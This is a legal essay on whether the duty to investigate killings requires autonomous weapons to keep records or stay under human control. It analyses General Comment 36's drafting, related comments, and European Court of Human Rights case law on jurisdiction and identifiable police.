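A person can decide on a mission without deciding on each killing. Suppose a commander sends a drone into a marked area for an hour, with instructions to attack anyone carrying a weapon, and it attacks a farmer carrying a spade. Investigators can learn who gave the order, on what authority and within what limits, but the order does not explain why the drone attacked the farmer. A decision about a mission usually does not show what information the weapon acted on.

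Investigators can sometimes learn more from the order to use the weapon. Heyns observes that an operator who sends a weapon somewhere without civilians has already distinguished between fighters and civilians. If a weapon uses facial recognition to find a particular person, a human has already chosen the target. An order can also explain a death when the weapon follows a very crude rule, as the East German mines did and the drones in "Terminator mode" reportedly did. That explanation may be a reason to prosecute whoever gave the order.

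The fourth premise is therefore false for very simple weapons. It is most plausible for weapons designed to tell one person from another, because the information they act on differs each time and disappears unless a device stores it. Awkwardly, the argument leads to stricter requirements for a weapon designed to spare civilians than for one that kills everybody in its path. The argument does not rule out indiscriminate attacks, though other rules forbid them.

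Some weapons attack the target their software has selected unless a person cancels the attack within a short time. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whose five levels of control Akkuş sets out, ranks these below systems in which a person must approve each attack. After a killing, investigators can ask the person why he did not intervene, and he may say that he was looking at another screen. Without records, they still would not know why the software chose the target.

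A state could instead accept automatic liability and compensate the relatives of anyone its autonomous weapons wrongly killed, regardless of fault. In 2013 Heyns suggested that the law might need to emphasize state responsibility more than individual responsibility. Automatic liability would spare relatives a lawsuit against a foreign manufacturer. But they would not learn from a payment why the man with the phone died, and the border force would not learn how to prevent a similar death. Automatic liability could help indirectly if having to pay for unexplained deaths led a state to keep better records.

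### A fully autonomous weapon with good records

If the border gun's records are complete and genuine and reach an independent investigator, the gun satisfies the audit-or-human rule even though no human chooses its targets. The argument from investigation therefore does not, by itself, require human control over lethal force.

Its supporters could add that records of this quality are unattainable in practice. The argument would still be about evidence, but its conclusion would then depend on the weapon and on current engineering. A gun bolted to a fence can send its data to a nearby server, but a small drone that is being jammed may be unable to send anything, and may destroy its own memory when it explodes. A rule based on this difficulty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and allow others, and it would have to change as recorders improved.

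The argument could also add the premise that a killing without a human decision is always arbitrary. Heyns reports that the philosopher Peter Asaro finds an implicit requirement in the law that a human decide to use lethal force. Akkuş disagrees, because the law forbids unreasonable killings, and a human may be able to check and justify afterwards what a machine did. But if Asaro is right, the argument for a ban no longer needs the duty to investigate, because the killing violates the substantive limb however well anyone can explain it.

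### The argument from criminal responsibility

Critics of autonomous weapons often make a different argument, that no individual could be criminally responsible for a machine's killing. They reason that the law must be able to punish someone for a serious unlawful killing, but it generally punishes people only for what they intended, knew or should have known. If a machine kills in a way nobody could have foreseen, nobody meets that condition, so they conclude that states should not use such machines. Either this argument or the one from investigation can succeed when the other fails.

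Suppose the border gun with full records had made very few errors in tests, and the commander had lowered the threshold for firing on good advice. Nobody could have foreseen that the software would mistake this phone for a handgun. Investigators can establish all of this, and they find nobody guilty of a crime. The argument from criminal responsibility counts against using the gun, but the argument from investigation does not.

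The gun without records can produce the opposite result, in which someone is liable for a killing that no one can explain. Suppose that parliament has closed the gap in responsibility by making whoever switches the gun on criminally liable whenever it kills an unarmed person. Prosecutors know whom to charge, and they can prove that the dead man carried only a phone. They still cannot tell whether the software misclassified the phone or the gun fired because of a fault, which only better records could have shown.

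The two arguments overlap at one point, because an adequate investigation must be able to lead to punishment where appropriate. A critic could say that no investigation of a machine's killing can do this, however good the records, if nobody involved can be held criminally liable. The Stockwell case does not refute this, because prosecutors could have charged an officer if the evidence had been stronger. Heyns makes the same distinction when he accepts that accountability often fails in practice but wants it to be possible in principle.

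The critic's point therefore depends on who can be held criminally responsible. The convictions over the East German border showed that commanders can be if they know that their weapons will kill unlawfully. The harder case is a commander who had no reason to expect the error. But a human officer who makes an honest and reasonable mistake may not be guilty of anything either, and that result does not make the investigation defective.

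## What General Comment 36 requires and what it leaves open

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* covers both the investigation of killings and autonomous weapons, but in separate paragraphs and without connecting them. Anyone who uses the comment to support the argument from investigation has to supply the connection.

### The legal weight of a general comment

A general comment is a document in which a UN committee explains how it interprets the treaty it monitors. The Human Rights Committee adopts such comments to help states fulfil their obligations under the Covenant, according to a meeting summary by UN Geneva (2016). States do not vote on the text, and it does not bind them as the Covenant does. But the Committee follows its own interpretations when it examines states' records and decides complaints from individuals. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling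 on a dispute between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations but did not have to adopt them.

How persuasive a passage is depends partly on what the UN Human Rights Committee based it on. Yuji Iwasawa, who chaired the Committee in April 2018, told his colleagues that general comments should codify the interpretation already developed in their decisions and not set new standards. The paragraphs on investigation largely meet that test, since the Committee supports them with decisions against Colombia, Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Kyrgyzstan and other states. It had no such decisions on autonomous weapons, and it cites only the 2013 report in which Heyns asked for national moratoria to support its conclusion about them.

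### Duties before and after a killing

Paragraph 13 deals with law-enforcement officials, including soldiers on law-enforcement missions. The Committee expects states to take measures against arbitrary killings, including "mandatory reporting, review and investigation of lethal incidents" and of incidents that endanger life. A state has to set up the reporting procedure in advance, and the procedure is useful only if somebody has something to report. A police officer who shoots a man can write down why, but if the imaginary border gun fires on its own, the officer on duty can report the shot and can give the reason only if the system stored it. This gives some support for requiring records, though the Committee was writing about officials and their training, not about software.

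Paragraph 19 contains the broadest duty that applies before anyone has died. It requires states to organise all the bodies through which they exercise public authority in a way that respects and protects life. This includes creating, by law, adequate institutions and procedures for preventing killings, investigating them and prosecuting those responsible. The Committee cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' 2009 "Cotton Field" judgment against Mexico, which concerned the murders of women in Ciudad Juárez. One could argue that an army is one of these bodies, and that a state makes its investigative procedures pointless if it gives the army weapons whose attacks nobody can reconstruct. But this argument extends to equipment what the Committee wrote about institutions and procedures.

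In paragraph 27, the Committee derives the duty to investigate much as the Strasbourg judges did in *McCann*. It treats the duty as implicit in the obligation to protect life, and reinforces it with the general duty to secure the Covenant's rights and the duty to give victims a remedy. A state must also investigate when its use of potentially lethal force created a serious risk of death but killed nobody. If the border gun had fired at the man with the phone and missed, the state would still have had to find out why it fired. With no body to examine, investigators would depend even more on the gun's records.

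The Committee gives several purposes for an investigation, including bringing those responsible to justice and drawing lessons for changing practices and policies so that violations do not recur. Drawing lessons is especially important for software, because every copy of a program may contain the same fault. An inquiry might identify the commander who installed the border gun without discovering why it fired. The border force would then not know whether its other guns were safe.

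Paragraph 28 comes closest to covering the facts that the argument from investigation is meant to protect. In it, the Committee asks states to take "appropriate measures to establish the truth", including "the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals" and the procedures their forces followed. The Committee's source for this wording is a 2010 UN study of targeted killings, written by Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as special rapporteur. In a targeted killing, officials usually choose a particular person in advance and can give their reasons. When software picks a stranger out of a camera image, "the reasons" could mean the commander's decision that armed people near the fence are targets, or whatever led the software to put the stranger in that category. The second reading fits the wording better, because the Committee asks about the targeting of individuals. On either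 reading, this is an obligation of means, so states must take appropriate measures to establish the reasons but need not succeed.

The Committee is stricter about deaths in custody. Under paragraph 29, if a prisoner dies in unnatural circumstances, the Committee presumes that the authorities killed the prisoner arbitrarily. The state can rebut this presumption only through a proper investigation that shows it complied with article 6, so it would lose the case if it had lost the evidence. A similar presumption for autonomous weapons would give states a strong reason to keep records. It would arguably be justified by analogy, since the state that operates the weapon also controls most of the evidence. But the Committee sets out no such presumption for firearms and other potentially lethal force. It refers only to a "particular duty to investigate", and only outside the immediate context of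 an armed conflict.

Relatives may be entitled to information even when a killing was lawful. In paragraph 56, the Committee says failing to tell them the circumstances of a death may violate their own rights under article 7 of the Covenant, which forbids torture and cruel or inhuman treatment. A state that never recorded why its weapon fired could tell them little. But the decision the Committee cites concerned a death in custody, so it is uncertain how much a family could demand after a battlefield strike.

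Paragraph 64 says that states in armed conflict "should, in general, disclose" their criteria for attacking people or objects when they expect deaths, including the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. The Committee cites its 2014 review of the United States, in which it criticised the secrecy around American drone strikes. A state that uses a neural network to find targets could disclose the categories it trained the network to recognise and the score at which the weapon fires. It might be unable to disclose which features of an image the network relies on, because nobody chose them. The requirement to disclose is also weaker than the requirement to investigate, since the Committee says states "must" investigate suspected violations of article 6 in armed conflict.

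### A conditional bar on autonomous weapons

In paragraph 65, the Committee says that states that use, buy, sell or develop any weapon must always consider its effect on the right to life. It gives autonomous weapons as an example, saying that developing systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including about legal responsibility. It concludes that such weapons should not be "developed and put into operation", in wartime or peacetime, unless "it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other applicable international law.

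This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. If tests are inconclusive, the state should leave the weapon unused, even if critics haven't proved it unlawful. But the Committee's paragraph does not ban autonomous weapons outright or mention human control. Once somebody has established that the weapon's use conforms with the law, the Committee raises no further objection there, even if no human chooses the targets.

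The Committee also does not say who must establish conformity, by what test, or whether anyone outside the government may check the result. Its wording would allow a defence ministry to carry out the assessment itself and keep it secret. In paragraph 14, the Committee asks for strict independent testing of Tasers and rubber bullets, which are meant not to kill, and for monitoring of their effects on life. It would be odd to accept an internal test for weapons that are meant to kill, but the Committee does not rule this out.

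Yuval Shany, a law professor who led the drafting of the comment as the Committee's rapporteur, later discussed the paragraph in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), written with the lawyer Yahli Shereshevsky. Shany and Shereshevsky compare the assessment to the legal review of new weapons under article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. They add that the Committee did not decide the outcome of the assessment in advance.

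### How the Committee arrived at the wording

The Committee debated the paragraph for two years. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2016) reports that an early version dealt with "lethal autonomous robotics" developed for military operations. Members could not agree on the last sentence, so they put it in square brackets to mark it as unresolved. They also added a reference to peacetime. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016), Shany explained on 12 July 2016 that they did this because, the week before, a robot had delivered the bomb that killed a man who had murdered five police officers in Dallas. Police controlled that robot remotely, so it was not autonomous in the sense used in later debates.

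The main debate took place on 3 April 2018, when the paragraph was number 12 in the draft. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) shows that the Committee had received many objections. Some states thought that new weapons were a matter for the law of war and outside the Committee's remit. Shany replied that the Committee was concerned with weapons that affected the right to life. Some submissions asked the Committee to delete the whole bracketed passage, and others only the words "developed and". Another concern was that the draft implied that no law on these weapons existed yet.

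Another submission, by contrast, asked the Committee to say that fully autonomous weapons should not be deployed at all. Shany rejected this because he did not think autonomous weapons were inherently harder to reconcile with the right to life than weapons that soldiers deploy on the battlefield. Later in the meeting he said that machines lack compassion but also lack the fear and hatred that sometimes lead soldiers to commit war crimes, and that they could sometimes be more precise. Heyns, by then a member of the Committee, said that individual members might well favour a complete ban but that in general there was no consensus for one. He wanted a text that would stay relevant for ten or twenty years.

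Shany would have preferred to address only the use of weapons. Ahmed Fathalla, another member, wanted to cover development too. He saw a trend towards restricting it in reviews of treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thought that new weapons threatened life even more than existing ones. Heyns agreed with Fathalla. Olivier de Frouville proposed deleting the final sentence because the Committee had no experience in the field, and Iwasawa was also reluctant to keep it. Heyns objected that the Committee would then be raising a concern without offering any guidance.

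Members also argued about the word "fully". De Frouville said a weapon that operated without significant human intervention and with consequences nobody could calculate would in practice be incompatible with article 6. A paragraph that set conditions for using "fully autonomous" weapons might therefore suggest that such a weapon could one day be lawful. Sarah Cleveland proposed dropping "fully", and Shany agreed because the paragraph would then cover more weapons, including hybrids of human and machine.

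The condition changed during the meeting. Shany had proposed allowing the weapons only under "a normative framework" that clearly provided for lawful use. Cleveland feared that readers would still infer that no adequate law existed, so she suggested that states "must not" put the weapons into operation until it was established that their use conformed with article 6. The condition then concerned the use of the weapon rather than the existence of suitable rules, which makes evidence about the weapon much more important.

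Shany accepted most of this but changed "until" to "unless". He warned that if the Committee chose "must", it would have to drop the reference to development. Cleveland thought "must" was stronger and would cover development by implication, because a state could not put a weapon into operation without first establishing that it complied with international law. According to Shany's summary of the amendments, the Committee kept the reference to development and used the weaker "should".

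The meeting ended without a vote, and Iwasawa asked Shany to prepare a new draft. Two days later the Committee adopted the amended paragraph, while Iwasawa again cautioned against creating new obligations, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*. Shany's summary on 3 April used the phrase "developed or put into operation", but the published comment has "developed and put into operation", as the earlier draft apparently did. This change remains unexplained. A state could argue that "and" allows it to build autonomous weapons as long as it does not use them. The argument is rather weak, because the Committee separately tells states to consider the right to life when they study and develop weapons.

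### The step from paragraph 65 to investigation

According to the record, nobody raised the investigation of deaths, evidence or record-keeping during the debate on the paragraph. The published text mentions compassion, judgment and legal responsibility but not investigation. A lawyer can still connect the paragraphs as follows. A state should not use an autonomous weapon unless that use complies with article 6. The Committee interprets article 6 as including a duty to investigate suspicious deaths, which covers the reasons for targeting a particular person. The state must therefore establish, before it uses the weapon, that investigators could find out those reasons.

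That argument has a gap between its second sentence and its conclusion. The Committee asks whether the *use* of the weapon conforms with article 6. A state could use a weapon lawfully, with every shot necessary and well aimed, and then investigate any suspicious death as thoroughly as the remaining evidence allowed. On that reading, the duty to investigate concerns what officials do afterwards and is not part of the test for the weapon. Human Rights Watch discusses investigation under the right to a remedy, which it places at the end of an autonomous weapon's lifecycle, where one would expect a duty that begins with a death.

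The Committee's cross-references also count against the connection. The paragraphs on investigation refer forward to paragraph 64, on armed conflict, and paragraph 64 refers back to them. Paragraph 65 comes next but has no such reference. This is weak evidence, since drafters forget cross-references, but it fits the record of the debate, in which the subject did not come up.

There are also good reasons to make the connection. The Committee wrote that the difficult questions "include" those about legal responsibility, so the list is open. Deciding who is responsible for a killing requires knowing something about how it happened. Article 6 is a single article, and the Committee did not limit the test to the ban on arbitrary killing. And if paragraph 19 requires states to prepare for investigations, it would be strange for a state to ignore them when it assesses a new weapon.

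These reasons support a modest version of the duty, under which a state should at least examine, before it uses an autonomous weapon, whether it could investigate the resulting deaths, and take reasonable steps to make that possible. They give much less support to a rule that a state may never use a weapon whose attacks investigators could not reconstruct, which the Committee could have written but did not. Even the modest version is an interpretation of the comment, which is itself an interpretation of the Covenant.

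### Stricter wording in two other comments

The Human Rights Committee was less cautious in *General comment No. 37* (2020), on the right of peaceful assembly. It said that fully autonomous weapons that, once deployed, can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used" for law enforcement during assemblies. Heyns was the rapporteur for this comment, which the Committee began preparing on 30 October 2018, at a meeting where it also dealt with the comment on the right to life (UN Human Rights Committee, *Summary record of the 3561st meeting*, 2018).

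This is a ban on deployment, with no exception for weapons that pass a test or keep good records. It also restores the word "fully", which the Committee had removed from the earlier comment. The ban covers only the policing of assemblies, where the state faces people exercising a right and the objection that weapons belong to the law of war is weak. It shows that the Committee could write an absolute prohibition when it wanted one, which makes it harder to read paragraph 65 as an implicit ban.

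The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, addressed the subject earlier, in its *General Comment No. 3* on the right to life (2015). It said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control, and that new weapons technology in general should be an option in hostilities only if it strengthens the protection of the lives of those affected. The Commission thus asked for human control directly, while the UN Committee asked for proof of conformity, though both wrote "should". *General Comment No. 3* also treats a failure to investigate as a violation of the right to life in itself, but does not give this as the reason for requiring human control. Heyns helped to draft this comment too, so the three texts are not entirely independent.

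### Human control for the sake of choice

In 2018 Shany held that autonomous weapons are not inherently worse for the right to life than weapons operated by humans. In 2025 he and Shereshevsky argued for human control even assuming that the machines obey the law of war better than soldiers do. They define human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the decision to attack a target while the attack is under way. They expressly leave aside whether holding people responsible requires human control.

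Shany and Shereshevsky start from the fact that the law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never obliges them to. They use an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have fired. An autonomous weapon would attack every lawful target it found, so neither the people who sent it nor the people facing it could hope for a different outcome. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the ability to choose otherwise, and the belief that others can, as part of human dignity.

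This argument and the one from investigation rest on different values. Orwell's decision left nobody dead, so there was no killing to investigate. The border gun with complete records would fail Shany and Shereshevsky's test if no operator could stop it, even though investigators could reconstruct every shot. An officer who watched the man and was free to hold fire would pass their test even if the system saved no images. They also see an important difference, at least for dignity, between autonomous weapons and software that only supports a human decision.

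They acknowledge that engineers might build a weapon that sometimes holds fire when the law would let it shoot. This would weaken their point about lawful force, although a program would still determine when it did so. They also accept that their argument might not hold if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering.

Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit requirement of human control in the law of war. They see some support in its general principle of humanity, but worry that if lawyers can derive new duties from humanity, armies may derive new permissions from military necessity. They find more support in human rights law, because the Human Rights Committee describes the right to life as including a life with dignity. The law of war usually takes priority on the battlefield because it is more specialised. But since it does not address human control, they suggest that human rights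 law could take priority on this one question, as some scholars argue it does for privacy and data protection.

Some of their textual support is weaker than it looks. They quote the Committee on "the central importance to human dignity of personal autonomy", but those words come from paragraph 9, which is about suicide and assisted dying. The Committee settled that wording on the same morning in April 2018 that it debated autonomous weapons, and according to the record nobody connected the two. Shany and Shereshevsky also read agency and choice into the open list in paragraph 65, just as a supporter of the argument from investigation would read evidence into it. They acknowledge that the existence of a human rights duty of meaningful human control is "in doubt", because the Committee raised difficult questions without answering them. Since they do not regard the right to life as absolute,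 they also accept that a state might justify an autonomous weapon by showing that it complies with the law of war better than a human operator would.

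## Whether the duty reaches war and killings abroad

An army might have no duty to investigate a killing if the law of war displaces human rights law on the battlefield, or if the state owes the person killed no duties under a human rights treaty. Whether either condition holds depends on the setting: policing at home, a border, open combat, or a country where the state is not at war.

### How the two bodies of law fit together

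Human rights law continues to apply during a war. Todeschini explains in *The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36* that the law of war governs only force clearly connected with the conflict. The rules for policing govern the rest, so a soldier who shoots a burglar far behind the front needs the same justification as a police officer would. The ban on arbitrary killing still applies in combat, but human rights bodies use the law of war to decide what is arbitrary. A soldier who kills an enemy fighter in compliance with the law of war generally does not violate the right to life.

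Canada and the United Kingdom told the UN Human Rights Committee not to superimpose human rights law on the law of war, according to the Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018). They considered the law of war *lex specialis*, a specialised body of law that takes priority over general rules. Yuval Shany, who led the drafting, replied that article 6 of the Covenant remained applicable despite this priority.

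The dispute matters more for investigations than for the killings themselves. The law of war requires states to prosecute war crimes, but Todeschini points out that it lacks the express standards for investigations that human rights law has. An army subject only to the law of war could more easily investigate itself in secret.

The Geneva Academy and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, addressed this problem in their non-binding 2019 *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. Just Security, an online forum on security law, reports that the experts spent an unexpectedly long time discussing the recording of military operations. Under the resulting guideline, armed forces should collect, document and keep information about operations from the earliest possible time.

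This supports a rule that weapons must keep records, even for people who think human rights law does not apply on the battlefield, because the recording starts before anyone suspects a violation. But the drafters had to allow for large differences in what militaries can feasibly do. An army could also argue that it complies by logging a drone's orders, launch time and search area, without saving the images the drone's software acted on.

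### Policing at home and border control

Under the Minnesota Protocol, the UN manual on investigating deaths, states should investigate every death they cause outside combat, even if no one suspects it was unlawful. The UN Human Rights Committee limits the duty to "potentially unlawful" deaths that the state knows or should know about. In policing, the two standards lead to much the same result, because someone has to check each time that there was an imminent threat to life.

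A police weapon that selected its own targets would therefore have to record every shot in a form that outside investigators could read. This should usually be practical, because police fire their weapons much less often than soldiers in battle, normally control the scene afterwards, and do not face radio jamming.

The duty to investigate is triggered in the same way at a border. Brehm notes that manufacturers advertise autonomous sentry guns for patrolling borders and guarding power plants as well as for combat. Suppose such a gun on a border killed a soldier from the neighbouring country by mistake. Brehm argues, drawing on work by the legal scholar Djemila Carron, that this would not start an armed conflict, because nobody intended to attack the other state. The rules for policing would still apply, and the border force would have to investigate the soldier's death. The neighbouring government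 might reasonably assume the attack was deliberate, so records of the error could also help prevent retaliation.

A killing by a border force may require an investigation even if the victim was on the other side of the fence. Brehm cites *Pad v. Turkey* (2007), in which Turkish helicopters killed people near the border with Iran. The European Court of Human Rights held that the deaths fell within Turkey's jurisdiction regardless of exactly where the victims had been.

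### Open combat

The UN Human Rights Committee requires armies to investigate "alleged or suspected" violations. They do not have to open a full investigation into every death in battle, since much of the killing is lawful. The Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) shows that the draft mentioned only allegations. Christof Heyns objected that states must also act on war crimes they should have known about, and Shany added "suspected", so an army cannot simply wait for a complaint.

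The Minnesota Protocol also calls for a preliminary check when an attack appears to have caused casualties. The army should establish the facts, including how accurate the targeting was, and must investigate fully if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime. When fighting or lack of access prevents investigators from meeting the usual standards, the state should publicly explain the limits.

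But an army can suspect a violation only if it learns something about the attack. A pilot may notice that the people she fired at were children, or soldiers may find the bodies. If a drone attacks alone and sends nothing back, its operators may never learn that it killed anyone unless they search the area afterwards, as the Ukrainians reportedly did after the "Terminator mode" test. A weapon for use in combat should therefore at least let its operators find out where it attacked and what it classified as a target. A full reconstruction requires more information, but without this much the army may be unable to make even the preliminary check.

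Shany suggested that states disclose their criteria for attacks "where possible", because several governments had said that disclosing particular targeting decisions would be unfeasible in large-scale hostilities. Mauro Politi, another member of the Committee, objected that this phrase would exclude weapons controlled by artificial intelligence from the paragraph. He presumably feared that states would say they could not explain how such weapons select targets. Other members thought the phrase gave states too much discretion, and the Committee replaced it with "should, in general, disclose".

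The duty might be much wider for a state that starts an illegal war. The Committee says that a state violates article 6 whenever its aggression causes deaths. Taken literally, this would require the state to investigate every death it caused, including those of enemy soldiers. The Committee does not draw this conclusion, and it is hard to imagine an army acting on it.

### A targeted killing outside a recognised war

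Suppose a state sends a drone to kill a suspected militant in a country where it is not fighting. The rules for policing apply, so the death alone requires an investigation. The state will often reply that it is at war with the militant's organisation. Investigators then need facts about the organisation, the fighting and the threat the man posed before they can decide which rules to apply.

Officials who plan such a strike may have watched the man for days, which gives them time to record their reasons for choosing him. But investigators may not be able to reach the place where he died, so the drone should transmit its images and targeting data before impact.

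A state could also deny that it owes any treaty duties to a person in another country. Human rights treaties protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. Lawyers disagree about when jurisdiction also covers people the state kills elsewhere.

### The dispute over jurisdiction

The UN Human Rights Committee says that the people whose right to life a state must respect include those abroad whose right to life is affected by its military or other activities "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) observes that this arguably expands the usual test, because the state needs control only over a person's enjoyment of the right to life, rather than over the person. For example, a drone operator can kill someone who is not in the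 state's custody.

The Committee chose this wording deliberately. Shany had proposed returning to a test of power over persons, but Andreas Zimmermann and Heyns objected that this would be narrower. The Committee also dropped a requirement that the impact be "significant", after Amnesty International and other organisations asked for a broader approach. Shany noted that the Committee had already applied the Covenant to cases involving drones.

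Several governments objected, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's record. Austria and the Netherlands asked the Committee to stay within the standards of the European Court of Human Rights, and France and Norway also thought the Committee was going further than the Court. Germany was mainly concerned about rescue at sea, which has little bearing on drone strikes. Canada wanted more deference to the state on whose territory the events took place.

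The United States rejected any application of the Covenant abroad. Article 2 protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the American government reads this as two conditions that must both be met. On that reading, the Covenant never requires an investigation of an American drone strike in another country, and any duty to investigate would have to come from the law of war or American law.

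The European Court of Human Rights has changed its approach to jurisdiction abroad. In *Banković* (2001), it held that NATO's bombing of Belgrade did not bring the people there within the bombing states' jurisdiction. In *Jaloud* (2014), it found that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over a death at a checkpoint in Iraq, even though Dutch soldiers were not manning it. Brehm cites the lawyer David Hart's point that requiring control in addition to force has an odd result, since soldiers who corner civilians in an alley could be answerable for killing them but a sniper a kilometre away could not.

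In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court found that Russia had no jurisdiction over deaths during the five days of active fighting in the August 2008 war, because nobody controlled the area amid armed confrontation in a "context of chaos". But it held that Russia still had to investigate those deaths, because there were allegations of war crimes, Russian forces took control of the area soon afterwards, and Georgia could not reach the Russian suspects. A month later, in *Hanan v. Germany*, the Court accepted that Germany had to investigate an airstrike in Afghanistan.

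The duty to investigate can thus apply to killings that the Convention's ban on killing does not cover. This extends the first premise of the argument from investigation but gives little support to the claim that the duty limits the choice of weapons. Russia's duty depended partly on what its forces did after the deaths. If the killing fell outside the Convention, it is difficult to argue that the Convention governed the earlier choice of weapon.

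In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025), the Court narrowed the exception for active fighting. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court, the judges took the view that a state can exercise authority and control over individuals by using force abroad, even outside territory it holds. They described Russia's attacks as "extensive, strategically planned" and incompatible with any notion of chaos. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) reports that the Court distinguished such attacks from unplanned violence. The Court did not overrule the 2021 judgment, so a state may still be able to rely on the exception in a sudden battle. The European governments' objection that the Committee goes further than the Court is now weaker, though the two tests are not identical.

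Violence by autonomous weapons is hard to classify as planned or unplanned. Someone plans where the weapon will search and what it may attack, but nobody plans its attack on a particular person. A government that had programmed the search area in advance would struggle to argue that the resulting deaths came from chaotic fighting. That argument would be stronger if soldiers released the weapon during an unexpected clash.

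Brehm identified a similar problem in 2017. Nils Melzer, an expert on targeted killing, argues that a state with enough control to kill a selected individual must respect that person's right to life. But software that searches for a pattern does not select an individual in this sense. Other scholars base jurisdiction on a drone's ability to watch and strike people, though the operators of an autonomous weapon may not see its targets. Under either theory, a state might owe its victims less because it had given up more control. Brehm rejects that result, arguing that states must not evade their human rights duties by adopting such weapons. The Committee's test largely avoids the problem, since a state can foresee that a weapon will kill people without knowing which people.

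The European Court of Human Rights' 2025 judgment in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* also dealt with the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed 298 people over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court found that Russia had effective control over the separatist areas there from 2014. The Court held that Russia had failed to investigate and to cooperate with the international investigation team. The team had established the broad circumstances, but relatives told the Court that they still did not know who had launched the missile, why, or on whose orders. Dutch prosecutors had suspended their inquiry into further suspects because the evidence had to come from Russia.

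Human control did not give the relatives these facts, because Russia, for which the crew acted, would not cooperate. A recorder on the launcher might not have helped either, since Russia could have withheld the data. The judges cited *Benzer v. Turkey* (2013), in which the Turkish authorities had refused to hand over the flight logs of jets that bombed villages.

The families of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 cannot use this case law to bring a case against Russia in Strasbourg. ULAG, a Ukrainian legal organisation, points out that the Court's jurisdiction over Russia ended on 16 September 2022. For later deaths, any claim that Russia must investigate under a human rights treaty would have to rely on the Covenant and the Committee's broader test.

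### Whether to build for the strictest setting

A state that buys a weapon for war may later use it for law enforcement. Brehm observes that armed forces increasingly carry out law enforcement, that police and military technologies are converging, and that soldiers at a roadblock may be fighting a war on one occasion and policing on another. A single operation can also shift between the two. Todeschini cites the ICRC's suggestion that it may be appropriate to treat a whole event as law enforcement if soldiers cannot tell fighters from rioting civilians in a crowd.

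This is an argument for building such weapons to the stricter standard from the start. Engineers who add a recorder later cannot recover what the weapon failed to record in earlier operations. Investigators may also need the records to decide which body of law applies. If a sentry gun outside a military camp kills a man, they have to know whether he was attacking the camp or had just walked too close. If the state left out the recorder because it expected only combat, it would be harder for anyone to check that the man died in combat.

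The main objection is that the law regulates how states use weapons, and the same weapon may be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Armies buy artillery that no police force could lawfully fire into a crowd, and nobody concludes that artillery must meet police standards. A state could likewise use a drone that keeps no records only in combat. Recording also carries military risks, because transmissions can reveal a position and an enemy who captures the drone's memory may learn how it selects targets. Standards for investigations during combat are looser partly because some evidence cannot be obtained there, and a design rule based on policing would ignore that.

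The case for the stricter standard is strongest for sentry guns, because manufacturers already sell them for both purposes and a gun that stays in one place can have a power supply and a data cable. The case is much weaker for a cheap drone that flies into its target at the front. A state could instead forbid transferring such drones to the police, or using them outside combat, until engineers had fitted a way to preserve the evidence. That would work only if the government obeyed the restriction, and a government willing to use military drones against its own citizens might do so before the evidence could be preserved.

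## Cases in which courts required forces to be identifiable in advance

Cases about masked police officers provide the best legal support for the third premise, that a state may not choose a means of killing that makes the facts unrecoverable. A state decides before an operation whether its officers will cover their faces, just as it decides whether a weapon will keep records, and either decision can defeat a later investigation. The European Court of Human Rights has said that masked officers should wear a number or other sign that lets investigators trace them. UN standards on firearms and the Court's judgments on custody records contain similar duties.

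### Riot police at a football match

*Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2017) concerns two spectators' encounters with police as they left a football match in Munich on 9 December 2007. The police had 227 officers on duty because they expected rival supporters to clash. Ingo Hentschel said that officers in black ran at the crowd with raised truncheons and that one of them hit him on the head, leaving a three-centimetre wound behind his ear. Matthias Stark said that an officer doused his face with pepper spray at close range and then struck his arm. Neither man could tell the officers apart, because the officers wore helmets with visors and displayed only their squad number, not their names or personal numbers. A riot squad had eight to ten members.

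The riot unit's video officers filmed the evening and, following their usual procedure, reviewed the footage and copied the parts they considered relevant onto a DVD. When Hentschel and Stark asked the authorities to secure the complete recordings, the originals no longer existed. The German government never clearly explained who had deleted them or when. The date of the deletion mattered because the press had reported the allegations within a week of the match, and by 18 December the police were planning an investigation.

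In 2008 a prosecutor found evidence that some officers had used truncheons disproportionately, including against women and children, but could not connect any act of violence to a particular officer. The prosecutor closed the case, reopened it a month later and closed it again in August 2009. By then investigators had interviewed about forty witnesses, including the squad leaders, but not the ordinary members of the three squads that the two men suspected. They also had not looked for the paramedic who had reportedly treated Hentschel at the stadium.

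The two men relied on article 3 of the European Convention, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court derives a duty to investigate from this article much as it derived one from the right to life in *McCann*. The men lost their claim about the alleged beating itself because the judges could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that officers were responsible. Medical certificates confirmed the injuries but not their cause, and the men had not filed criminal complaints until March and April 2008. The judges would have required Germany to explain a prisoner's injuries, but they did not do so here because the men were not under police control at the time of the alleged attack.

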